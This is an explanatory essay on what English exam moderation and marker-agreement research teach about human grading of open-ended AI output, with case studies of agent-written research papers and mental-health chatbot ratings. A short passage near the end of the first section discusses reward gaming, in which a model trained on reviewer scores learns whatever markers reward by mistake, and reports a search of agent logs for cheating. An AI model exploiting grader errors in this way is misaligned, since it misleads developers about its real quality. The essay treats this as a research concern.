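# What exam moderation teaches about reliable human grading of open-ended AI work

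## How exams are marked, and why AI work now needs human markers

In England most pupils take GCSE exams at about sixteen, and many take A levels two years later. Several exam boards write and mark the papers, and a regulator, Ofqual, oversees them. Many questions have no single right answer. An essay on the causes of a war, for example, can earn full marks in many different ways, so someone has to read it and judge what it is worth. The boards hire current and former teachers as examiners, and by Ofqual's count they needed 63,000 for the summer of 2018. Getting them all to mark to one standard is hard, and the boards have developed a set of procedures for it.

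People who evaluate AI systems now have a similar problem. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but no such check can establish whether a research proposal is worth funding or whether medical advice suits the patient who asked for it. Someone has to read the work and score it. A marker is anyone who uses judgement to score an exam answer or an AI output. An autograder is an AI model that scores work in place of a human marker.

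### One essay, from question to grade

Beach, then a director at Ofqual, explained in *Making the grade* (2015) that senior examiners start drafting a question paper up to two years before the exam. Each question has a rubric, the written rules for awarding marks, which exam boards call a mark scheme. For an essay, such as a 25-mark A-level history question, the rubric typically describes several levels of answer, from a bare list of facts to a sustained argument, and gives a range of marks for each.

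Examiners work in a hierarchy. A chair of examiners is responsible for standards across a subject, a chief examiner for a whole qualification and a principal examiner for a single paper. Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014) counts all three as senior examiners. Below them, team leaders each supervise a group of ordinary examiners, who do most of the marking.

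After the exam, the board usually scans each student's script and splits it up by question. One examiner then marks many students' answers to the same question without knowing whose they are, according to the official guide *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025). Splitting the scripts also guards against the halo effect, where a marker who has just read a brilliant answer to question 1 tends to think well of the same student's answer to question 2. Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory* cites a 2014 Ofqual study in which marking by question helped to reduce this effect.

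Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some of that year's answers and agree a mark for each, called the definitive mark. The other markers then go through standardisation, in which they train on these answers until they apply the rubric alike. Cambridge International's *Producing assessments*, which describes that board's own methods, says that to pass, markers must apply the mark scheme in the same way as the principal examiner. Markers therefore learn, in part, one senior person's reading of the rubric. Boards also set a tolerance, which is the largest gap they accept without action between a marker's mark and a reference mark such as the definitive mark. If the definitive mark is 17 and the tolerance is 2, any mark from 15 to 19 is accepted. Examiners in England have on average 20 years of teaching experience and 10 years of examining experience, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE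 and A Level marking works* (2026), but each must still show on a sample of real answers that they can mark to the standard.

Live marking of a paper then takes three or four weeks. During this time the board checks for severity, which is how harshly a marker scores on average compared with others marking the same work, and for rater drift, which is a change over time in a marker's severity, accuracy or use of the scale. When marking is on screen, most boards do this with seeds, which are answers with definitive marks that they add to a marker's work without telling the marker. When marking is on paper, a senior examiner samples it. At the exam board AQA, the sample is the first 10 scripts and another 15 at the halfway point, according to AQA's *Quality assessment*. Some boards instead use double marking, in which two markers score the same work independently and the board combines their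 marks. If the two marks are far apart, the answer goes to adjudication, in which the markers discuss it or a further marker decides the mark.

Our history student may also have written coursework, which teachers at the school can mark. Here the board uses moderation, which means it checks a sample of the school's marks and adjusts the whole set if the marking is too strict or too generous.

The essay now has a mark, say 18 out of 25, but no grade. An awarding committee uses statistical predictions and students' scripts to set the grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade. A school that doubts the result can ask the board for a review of marking.

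### Reliability, validity and comparability

Most of these procedures aim to improve reliability, the degree to which the same work would get the same score from other markers or on another occasion. Reliability falls when markers cannot tell from the work what its author meant or knew (inferential uncertainty), or when the rubric does not settle what counts as good (definitional uncertainty).

Validity is separate from reliability. A score is valid if it measures what it should. Suppose five markers score an AI-written summary of the evidence on a drug, out of 20. Their rubric rewards clear structure, balance and full references, and after careful standardisation all five give it 16 or 17. The summary states a dose ten times too high, but nobody takes marks off because the rubric doesn't cover the dose. Another five markers with the same training would also give 16 or 17, so the scores are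 reliable but not valid. Standardisation may even have done harm, because a pharmacist on the panel who wanted to give the summary 3 would have seemed, during training, to be out of line with the definitive mark.

Comparability means that equal scores from different years, markers or rubric versions represent equal quality. The markers on a panel can agree perfectly with one another this year and still be two marks more lenient than last year's panel. If so, an AI model whose score rises from 14 to 16 between the two years has not improved.

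### What still needs a human marker in late 2026

Much AI work can be marked without a human. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list dozens of tests that a program scores, such as reproducing a published computation, winning a data-science contest, or making a small model train faster. They argue that a program cannot score the choice of hypotheses, the decision about what evidence would settle a question, or the recognition that an approach has failed and it is time to start over. Other fields also have work that programs cannot fully mark. A test suite shows that software runs, but gives little evidence of whether a colleague could maintain it. A human has to confirm that the steps follow in a proof written in ordinary prose, though not in one written in a formal language.

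METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has moved in this direction. Its best-known measure rates models on tasks whose difficulty is judged by how long people took to complete them. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

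The judges of the designs were therefore METR employees, who know what a good evaluation needs. Newsroom America does not report how many took part. The number matters because a verdict that six people reached separately is stronger evidence than one person's opinion. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. If a design can be near or above the bar and still be of no use to the staff, the bar and usefulness must be different standards, and how good the models look depends on which one is quoted. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

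Kirgis and colleagues give much more detail about their judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was whether a language model's "personas" break down into traits that researchers can control by altering the model's weights. The other called for a detector to warn when a certain kind of model for tabular data becomes less accurate in use. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit. The original papers' authors then graded the results.

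Each agent's paper received one written review. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the work on personas and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto the work on the detector. Kirgis and colleagues credit two more of the original authors, Konstantinos Voudouris and Stephan Rabanser, as reviewers, so at most four people stand behind two sets of scores. Their task was to review the papers as they would for a top conference, on a form modelled on that of NeurIPS, with written strengths and weaknesses and these ratings:

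| Rating | Scale | Personas paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1–4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance | 1–4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality | 1–4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall | 1–6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 1–5 | 4 | 5 |

An exam board would object to this marking on several grounds. Each paper got only one set of scores, so their reliability can't be measured, and the gap between the 2 and the 1 could come from the papers or from a difference in severity between Africa and Nguyen. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and this shows in places. Africa added a side comment, which he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". He was objecting to a different approach as much as to a bad one.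 Rabanser also belonged to the core team that ran the experiment.

The rejections are still hard to attribute to bias. The lowest accepting score on this scale is 4, so bias would have to have made Africa two points too harsh and Nguyen three. An outsider can also check their main reasons. The detector agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "proof by example", which is a fault regardless of any bias in the reviewer. However, the verdict covers only two papers and one main model, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In a rerun of the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found many of the same failings, based on their own reading of the output.

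They could instead have submitted the agents' papers to a conference and let reviewers judge them blind, but they decided against it partly because conference reviewing is so unreliable. NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. As Kirgis and colleagues summarise the results, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Disagreement was lower across all decisions than for accepted papers because both committees rejected most submissions and often agreed on the weak ones.

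### What differs from an exam

The first difficulty is small numbers. An exam board has thousands of answers to one question and can set some aside for training markers and for seeds. Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, and say they could study no more because each needed days of reading by experts in the exact question. For a question at the edge of a field, there may be only a few such experts in the world, and some of them will have a rival answer of their own, as happened here.

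Exam boards also rely on the cohort, the year group that sits the exam, being large and similar from year to year. According to Beach, the basic principle is that if this year's students are similar in ability to last year's, overall results should be comparable. AI evaluators have no year group, and they can't assume that a new model is similar in ability to the old one, since they usually test it because they suspect it is better. When scores rise, they therefore can't use this check to tell whether the work is better or the marking is more lenient.

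Markers also have to deal with answers that nobody anticipated. Students who have followed the same course tend to write the same dozen kinds of essay, and a good rubric covers most of them. The detector question asked for a detector, but the agent mostly argued that one kind of detector could not beat existing methods. A rubric written in advance might well have had no line for that. Nguyen could deal with it only because he had worked on the problem. He knew from experience that the signals the agent tried do fail, so he could separate this correct observation from the bad inference the agent drew from it.

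Prose is a weaker sign of quality in an AI-written paper than in an exam answer. A student who does not understand the topic usually shows it by writing little or straying from the point. A language model can write a complete, fluent paper even when the research is poor, so a wrong step reads much like a right one. Nguyen complained that the writing was so even that he could not quickly tell what was important from what was noise. Africa found the other paper so dense and hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. The first versions were worse, and the team had asked for more readable ones. The exam boards' remedy for the halo effect does not help much either, since a marker cannot judge a paper's conclusion without reading its methods.

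The last difference is that developers can train a model directly on the scores its outputs receive. Students study old mark schemes, but exams have no close parallel to this kind of training, which is called reinforcement learning. Newsroom America credits it with gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research quality could drive quick progress in the same way, but they are less sure that AI reviewers can judge research reliably. The agents' built-in reviewer rejected every draft over fifteen rounds, but both papers were bad, so the result doesn't show whether it can tell good work from bad or would reject everything.

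The agents' response to those reviews gives some idea of what training on scores might do. They narrowed their claims and added caveats, round after round, without rethinking the research. Nguyen gave the detector paper the lowest possible mark for quality but praised its honesty and its thorough account of its limitations. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs for deceit and found no significant cheating of that kind. Still, the agents had learned to supply caveats within a week, with no training. A developer who trained on such reviews for months would teach the model whatever the markers reward, including what they reward by mistake, and a mistake shared by all the markers would not show up as disagreement between them.

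## Why qualified markers disagree

Two examiners who have passed the same training can still give one essay 14 and 18 out of 25. The cause might be a vague rubric or a page that one examiner skipped, and an exam board needs to know the cause because each requires a different remedy. Black and Newton divided the causes into four categories in *Tolerating difference of opinion* (2016).

A procedural error is a failure to follow the marking procedure, such as leaving a page unread or applying the wrong rubric. An attentional error is a lapse of concentration, such as misreading a crucial word or typing in the wrong mark. The other two causes of disagreement are kinds of uncertainty. With inferential uncertainty, markers guess differently at what the author meant. With definitional uncertainty, each marker relies on a slightly different idea of quality. Procedural and attentional errors produce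 wrong marks, but when the disagreement comes from uncertainty, more than one mark can be legitimate.

### Six marks for one proposal

Suppose an AI model writes a research proposal and six specialists mark it out of 20. The proposal has a brilliant idea, which is that a signal inside a chatbot might reveal when it has lost track of something the user said earlier. But the test is flawed because it compares long conversations with short ones, and the long ones also contain harder questions. The signal might therefore reflect only how difficult the questions are. The rubric reserves marks of 16 to 20 for "an original idea with a convincing test".

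The first marker gives 18 without opening the appendix that contains the details of the test, although the instructions require everyone to read it. This is a procedural error, so the evaluator should correct the mark and then change the procedure, for example by using software that accepts no mark until the marker has opened every file.

The second marker reads the appendix at the end of a long day, misses the line about harder questions and gives 17. The remedy for this lapse of attention is a second reader, shorter sessions, or a box on the form where markers write how the two groups of conversations differ, which makes the problem hard to miss.

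The third and fourth markers both notice the harder questions and the promise that the conversations "will be matched where possible". The third takes this to mean matched for difficulty and gives 14. The fourth takes it to mean matched for topic and gives 9. This is inferential uncertainty, because the sentence supports either reading and the markers lack the information to choose between them. An exam board can't ask the student what they meant. An evaluator can ask the model, but the question may alert the model to the flaw, and the markers would then be scoring its response to a hint. It is safer to tell every model in advance to state its controls, and to tell the markers to credit only what is on the page. That rule can be hard on a student, since an exam is supposed to measure what the student knows. This matters less with a research proposal, because the reader mainly wants to know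 whether the study would work as written.

The fifth and sixth markers agree on every fact. Both think the idea is brilliant and that the matching won't fix the test. The fifth gives 15, because good ideas are rare and a colleague could repair the test in an afternoon. The sixth gives 6, because the study can't answer its own question. A month of training in careful reading would not bring them closer, because they disagree about what the mark means, and someone has to decide what it is for. The fifth marker is about right if human researchers are looking for ideas to develop, and the sixth is if an AI agent is going to run the study unsupervised. The rubric could then award separate marks for idea and test, or cap the total when the test cannot work.

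The six marks average about 13, a respectable score that gives no hint of any of this.

### What examiners disagree about in practice

Morin, Black and colleagues (2018) tested the typology in a study for Ofqual, *A study of hard-to-mark responses*. They recruited seven groups of experienced examiners, four in English language and three in biology, and gave each group 100 scripts from summer 2016. Each examiner marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed another 50 that still carried the original marks. The researchers then picked out answers with awkward patterns of marks, 64 in biology and 56 in English, and spent a day with each group discussing why the marks differed. Two researchers used the recordings to assign one or more causes to each answer, and a third settled their disagreements.

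| Cause | Biology (64 answers) | English language (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | 21 | 15 |
| Attentional error | 23 | 2 |
| Inferential uncertainty | 51 | 35 |
| Definitional uncertainty | 15 | 46 |

(Morin and colleagues give the figure for definitional uncertainty in English as 48 in one passage and 46 in another.)

In biology the examiners mostly disagreed about what a student had meant. The mark for one genetics answer depended on whether a handwritten letter was F or f, since a capital stands for a dominant version of a gene and a small letter for a recessive one. Another student wrote "mindset" where the rubric had "psychological effects", and examiners disagreed about whether that was close enough. A third wrote that glycogen levels would be "a lot lower for the healthy man". Some examiners mentally inserted "than" before "for", which reverses the meaning and makes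 the answer right, and the marks covered the whole available range. Attentional errors in biology came mainly from searching for keywords. Examiners gave credit for "vasoconstricts" although the student had written that the blood does this, rather than the blood vessels. Handwriting is not a problem in AI work, but keyword-spotting could well be a bigger problem there, since a language model rarely leaves out the expected terms.

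In English, the most common difficulty was marking answers that were strong in some respects and weak in others. Rubrics with levels tend to group qualities as if they always occur together, so they are hard to apply to such answers. One examiner described an answer with strong language, real empathy and poorly constructed sentences as "a bit of a mixed bag". Sometimes the rubric also contradicted itself. For example, the top level could require an answer to stay focused on the question throughout, while the general guidance was to ignore irrelevant material.

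Other English answers showed an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. The levels ran from simple spelling to complex spelling, but a student might spell difficult words correctly and easy ones wrongly. Some answers made implausible claims. Students asked to write about organising a school event promised an appearance by Rod Stewart, or clean water for a small city for £500. Markers had to assess the quality of the writing, and it was unclear from the rubric whether the claims had to be plausible. Anyone who marks AI-written plans will meet the same difficulty.

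Of the 46 English answers with definitional uncertainty, 28 also had inferential uncertainty. In such cases, examiners took slightly different things from an answer and also valued them differently, which widened the range of marks they could defend. Some subtle answers looked pedestrian until an examiner reread them. Examiners judged other answers by surface features. One said, "I see football, I see band 4, straightaway," and others went by length and legible handwriting, or by their belief that the author was a boy.

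Morin and colleagues classify these shortcuts as inferential uncertainty because examiners use them to fill gaps in the evidence. That seems too generous, because a mark based on the topic or the student's supposed sex is not a legitimate difference of opinion. Morin and colleagues acknowledge that some such marks might count as errors. The label matters in practice because an evaluator who treats a marker's liking for long, confident AI answers as a matter of opinion will leave it alone when they should retrain the marker.

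The counts can't show how often each cause occurs in ordinary marking. Every script had gone back to the exam board because a school challenged its mark, and the researchers then selected the hardest answers from those scripts. The examiners did not always remember what marks they had given, so some of their explanations were reconstructions. The finding that all 120 answers fitted the four categories is also weaker than it looks, since each meeting opened with a presentation about those categories and Black had helped to devise them. The contrast between the subjects is more convincing, because the researchers used the same method in both.

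Evidence from AI work weakly supports separating inferential uncertainty from real differences of opinion. In HealthBench, a large test of medical AI, physicians judge whether a model's answer to a health question meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For some of the questions, another group of physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty was present. Compared with questions that had no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, but almost the same (1.01 times) when the medicine itself was unsettled.

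Supplying missing information may therefore reduce disagreement, although here the information was missing from the patient's question, not from the answer that the physicians marked. The effect also accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas could predict little of the rest from medical specialty, the wording of the criteria or the length of the answers. To find out why two markers disagree about a particular answer, an evaluator probably has to ask them, as Morin and colleagues did.

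### When experts have different ideas of good care

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected a reply to each from four language models, 360 in all. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and practising on sample replies. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

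The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on all eight criteria. Jafari and colleagues measured it with a coefficient that estimates how much of the variation in one rater's scores reflects real differences between the replies. By a common convention, anything under 0.40 is poor. The highest value was 0.295, for active listening, and the lowest was 0.087, for boundaries and disclaimers, meaning how clearly the chatbot conveys its own limits. The psychiatrists also differed slightly more over replies about suicidal thoughts than over replies about ADHD, by 0.14 of a point on the five-point scale.

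When rating boundaries, Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a high rating required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both had read the replies correctly but disagreed about what a good reply must contain, which is a clear case of definitional uncertainty.

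Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement among the three psychiatrists to their different clinical philosophies. Expert A put safety first, Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and Expert C emphasized the user's cultural context. The researchers doubt that more discussion would have produced meaningful agreement, because either one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible philosophy or the group would simply have conformed.

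But the study had only one psychiatrist for each school, so it can't separate the effect of the school from that of the person. The example that Jafari and colleagues rely on most also looks fairly easy to fix. The rubric could have specified whether a reply needs an explicit reminder. Expert A could then apply that rule while thinking it unnecessary, much as examiners apply mark schemes that they would have written differently. People could still argue about what chatbots ought to do, but they would be arguing about one line of the rubric instead of 360 ratings.

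*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this works. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom showed signs of suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their form had 30 items about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that failed to remind an at-risk user that it was an AI got a "suboptimal" rating, which settles the dispute between Experts A and C roughly in C's favour. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The three psychiatrists' agreement was 0.147 on a version of the same coefficient.

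The form probably explains only part of the agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have shared a view of good care before they started. They also received feedback after every 30 conversations. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which 15 clinicians used a previous version of the rubric after limited training. Their ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the item. Both the rubric and the training changed between the two trials, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

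HealthBench found that the identity of the physician accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, but this doesn't rule out rival schools. The figure measures only whether a physician is harsh or lenient across the board. A physician who was strict about disclaimers and relaxed about everything else would barely affect it.

### Is there a true mark?

Morin and colleagues relied heavily on the principal examiner to separate mistakes from legitimate opinions. They counted a mark as a procedural error if the principal and others in the meeting put it outside the acceptable range, and the English examiners tended to defer to their principals. Exam boards work in much the same way. *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?* (Benton, 2019) describes the assumption that the principal examiner's judgement defines the correct mark, and that ordinary examiners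 who differ from it are wrong even if many of them agree with one another. The practical advantages are that the board has one person who can settle hard cases, and has a standard before anyone else has marked anything.

For short factual questions, the principal examiner's mark can reasonably count as correct. For essays, Bramley (2007) argued in *Quantifying marker agreement* that the principal examiner's mark has a privileged status but is not necessarily right, because no fixed procedure turns an essay into a correct number. Beth Black argued similarly in Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don’t …yet* (2019). She wrote that if some examiners give an essay 7 and others 8, it would be hard to call the 8 an error, though that does not make every mark legitimate.

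Yet Ofqual also uses the definitive mark to measure the quality of marking. In the same article, Black put the average chance of receiving the grade that the principal examiner would have given at about 0.96 in maths, but only 0.55 to 0.6 in history and English. Tes, a magazine for teachers, remarked that sceptics might accuse Ofqual of inconsistency, with some justification. If a different grade can be equally legitimate, a figure of 0.55 does not mean that only 55% of grades are correct. We can't tell how many of the other 45% are wrong without estimating how many of them were also legitimate.

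The rival view is much older. In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), Edgeworth defined the true mark as the mean of the marks that an indefinite number of equally competent examiners would give. On this view the principal examiner is one good judge among many. Edgeworth thought that marks scatter around the true value as measurement errors do, and tested the comparison by collecting 96 guesses of his own weight. The average was 10 stone 11 pounds, which was right. But when he asked how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a sovereign, a gold coin, about half of the 80 guesses were above 50, and the correct answer was six. Averaging removes the quirks of individual judges but keeps any mistake that most of them share, and there is no independent measurement of an essay's quality to show whether the average is right.

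Benton used students' results in other exams as an indirect test of whether principal examiners mark better than ordinary ones. If they do, their marks should predict those results at least as well as the pooled marks of ordinary examiners. Across 724 exam papers, the pooled marks predicted slightly better. In science and maths, the average correlation with other results was 0.793 for pooled marks and 0.788 for the principal examiners' definitive marks. In a group consisting largely of the humanities and arts, the figures were 0.771 and 0.744. A single ordinary examiner's marks predicted less well than the principal's, the pooled marks of two did almost as well, and those of three or more tended to do better.

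Results in other exams are a questionable measure of how well a history essay was marked, though. Fluent writing helps a student in every essay subject, so examiners who are easily impressed by fluency could predict those other results better while marking history worse. Benton considers a similar explanation and dismisses it as fanciful, but Morin and colleagues heard examiners describe marking by such features. The ordinary examiners had also trained on the principal's standard, so their average may be that standard with individual slips removed rather than an independent opinion.

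Edgeworth's definition also requires the judges to be estimating the same thing, and the psychiatrists were not. The average of Expert A's 4 and Expert C's 2 is 3, which neither of them would defend, and Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for this reason. Averaging would suit only some of the six marks for the research proposal. The 18 and the 17 rest on mistakes, so the evaluator should have those markers read the proposal again. Averaging the 14 and the 9 is reasonable because both markers were trying to work out the same fact about the matching. The 15 and the 6 average 10.5, which helps neither researchers looking for ideas nor someone about to let an agent run the study, so whoever is in charge of the rubric has to choose between them.

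## How agreement between markers is measured

Evaluators usually sum up how well their markers agree in a single number, and the same marks can look excellent or poor depending on the measure they choose. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two markers give the same mark. In *Marking consistency metrics*, a study for Ofqual, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2018) reviewed international research on six-mark tasks. Markers in those studies gave exactly the same mark to between 46% and 75% of answers, and came within one mark of each other on 87% to 98%. Chance inflates the looser measure, since two people who picked marks from 0 to 6 at random would be within one mark of each other 39% of the time.

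Chance agreement matters even more when most answers deserve the same verdict. Suppose two clinicians each judge 100 AI-written answers, and each calls 90 safe and 10 unsafe. They agree on 84 answers, only two of which both called unsafe. If they had assigned their verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (84 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.11. If each clinician had called half the answers unsafe and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68.

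Plain kappa counts marks of 17 and 18 as the same level of disagreement as marks of 7 and 18, which makes little sense for marks. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the gap, usually the square of the gap. The evaluator divides the average penalty by the average that random pairing of the two markers' marks would produce, then subtracts the result from 1. If the actual average is 2 and the random one is 10, weighted kappa is 0.8. The choice of penalty matters because, with squares, a single four-mark gap adds as much penalty as sixteen one-mark gaps. A value of 0.8 could come from scattered disagreements or from one marker being consistently harsher, which is easier to correct.

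The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. It is 1 if markers never differ and near 0 if the marks are unrelated to the work. Versions of the ICC differ in whether they count differences in severity as disagreement, and in whether they describe one marker's marks or the average of a panel's, which is always more reliable. An ICC is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the version.

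### Splitting the variation into parts

Generalizability theory takes the idea behind the ICC further, by estimating how much each source contributes to the variation in marks. Suppose a large pool of markers scores AI-written reports out of 20, and each report goes to a marker picked at random. The variance of the marks, which is their average squared distance from the mean, might split like this:

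- 4 from the work, because some reports are better than others
- 1 from the markers, because some are harsher than others
- 3 from the remainder, which includes everything from a missed page to one marker's fondness for a particular method

The reliability of a single mark is then 4/8, or 0.50. If two markers score each report independently and the evaluator averages their marks, the last two parts halve, and reliability rises to 4/6, or 0.67.

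Now suppose that the reports come from several leading AI models that are about equally good, so that the variance from the work is only 0.5. The reliability of a single mark falls to 0.5/4.5, or 0.11, even though the markers work just as carefully. Their typical error is still 2 marks (the square root of 1 + 3), but the typical difference in quality between reports has shrunk from 2 marks to 0.7. These marks can't rank the reports, but the low reliability is not a reason to retrain the markers. Adding a few terrible reports to the pile would raise reliability without any improvement in the marking.

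Publishing the typical error in marks next to the reliability therefore helps. Someone checking whether a report clears a fixed bar of 12 mostly needs the error, while someone ranking reports needs the reliability. The split also helps evaluators decide what to change. If one marker scores everything, severity moves every mark by the same amount and no longer affects the ranking, which raises reliability in the first example from 4/8 to 4/7. The remainder is harder to reduce, and evaluators can't tell how much of it is carelessness unless the same marker scores some reports twice.

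The psychiatrists' low agreement on chatbot replies was this kind of figure. It may have been low partly because the replies were alike, since all four chatbots were probably trained to write cautiously. But that can't explain the dispute between Experts A and C over disclaimers.

### A physics exam with ten students

In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four physics instructors mark handwritten answers to one exam problem. Students had to work out when a stone thrown from a library roof lands, how fast it is going and whether it hits a pool. The rubric covered six skills, each scored from 0 to 3. The instructors practised on other answers, then separately marked ten real ones.

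The ICC for all ten answers was 0.88. For the seven that were clearly strong or clearly weak it was 0.92, and for the three in the middle it was 0.28. Tang and colleagues conclude that partial understanding is hard to mark consistently. But the three middle answers had average marks of 11.5, 13.5 and 14.25, while the averages for all ten ran from 4.75 to 18, so the ICC would have dropped in any case. The published marks are detailed enough to separate the two effects:

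| Source of variance | All ten answers | Three middle answers |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between answers | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Differences in severity | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Remainder | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| ICC for one marker | 0.88 | 0.28 |

(Tang and colleagues describe their ICCs as the reliability of the average mark, but 0.88 is the value for a single marker. For the average of four it would be 0.97.)

If the instructors had disagreed about the middle answers only as much as they did overall, the narrow range alone would have lowered the ICC to 0.34. Their extra disagreement on those answers lowered it further, to 0.28. The typical error was about 2.1 marks on the middle answers and 1.7 on the others.

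The table still shows a sign of real difficulty, because differences in severity are much larger for the middle answers. The fourth instructor marked the three middle answers four marks lower on average than the first instructor did, but the other seven only about half a mark lower. The two probably agreed about what complete and failed solutions are worth and disagreed about half-right ones. Three students are far too few to establish this pattern, and the widest disagreement was over a weak answer, which got 7, 5, 6 and 1. One of the published marks is also a 20 on a scale that stops at 18.

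For a further round, the instructors replaced the rubric with a checklist that gave points for particular steps in each part of the problem, and marked ten different answers. The ICC rose to 0.94 overall and 0.89 for the middle group. Tang and colleagues credit the checklist. It may well have helped, since the typical error fell from 1.8 marks to 1.4 on a slightly longer scale. However, all four instructors gave full marks to three of the new answers, compared with one in the first round, and perfect answers are easy to agree on. Without the perfect answers, the typical error fell only from 1.9 marks to 1.6. The middle group also seems to have changed. Tang and colleagues do not list its members, but for its ICC to reach 0.89 it almost certainly had to include one of the two answers that averaged below 7, which gives it a far wider range than before. A fair test of the checklist would have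 used it and the original rubric on the same answers.

The study also shows how a pooled ICC can conceal a bad marker. Tang and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to the panel as a fifth marker, and the ICC in the first round rose from 0.88 to 0.89. Yet GPT-4o gave full marks to six of the ten answers, while the instructors had agreed on full marks for only one. In the later round, the researchers sometimes showed it an example of a perfect solution first, and it then gave an average of between 3 and 6 to an answer that the instructors had marked at 14.5. The ICC for the whole panel still stayed at 0.78 or above. A pooled ICC can stay high when four markers agree and the fifth does not, so an evaluator testing an autograder should compare its marks directly with the human average.

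### The probability of the definitive grade

An ICC means little to a student, who wants to know whether another examiner would have given the same grade. Rhead and colleagues estimated something close to this from 16.4 million marks that examiners gave in summer 2017. Nearly all of these marks were for seeds, the pre-marked answers that boards mix into examiners' work.

For each question, the researchers subtracted the definitive mark from the examiner's mark and calculated the average and variance of the differences. They added up the averages and the variances across all the questions in a paper to get the likely error in a student's total. For each possible total, they then used a normal (bell-shaped) curve to work out how often an error would push it over a grade boundary. Finally, they averaged the results, giving more weight to totals that more students had received.

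Suppose that the errors on a paper have a standard deviation of 3 marks, so that about two-thirds of totals are within 3 marks of the definitive one, and that each grade is 10 marks wide. A student in the middle of a grade has about a 90% chance of getting the definitive grade, and a student on a boundary about 50%. For students spread evenly across the grade, the average is 76%. If the grades are only 5 marks wide, the average falls to 55%, although the marking hasn't changed. Because the average depends only on the ratio between the size of the errors and the width of the grades, the board could get back to 76% by either halving the errors or doubling the width. Rhead and colleagues point out that the width depends largely on whether the questions spread students out, so some of what looks like poor marking is caused by poorly set questions.

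The probability is higher for a whole qualification than for one of its papers. Grades on three papers combined are three times as wide, but the papers' errors partly cancel, so the combined error is only about 1.7 times as large. In the example, that would raise the probability from 76% to about 86%.

| Subject | Average for one paper | Whole qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.88 | 0.96 |
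| Biology | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Economics | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Religious studies | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| History | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The figures for whole qualifications were read off Ofqual's chart in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That's the good news…* (2019), from the higher education think tank HEPI. They are based on fewer papers than the figures in the other column, because Rhead and colleagues had complete data for only some qualifications. The lowest was 0.52, for a qualification in English language and literature. In every qualification, the chance of being no more than one grade away was above 0.95.

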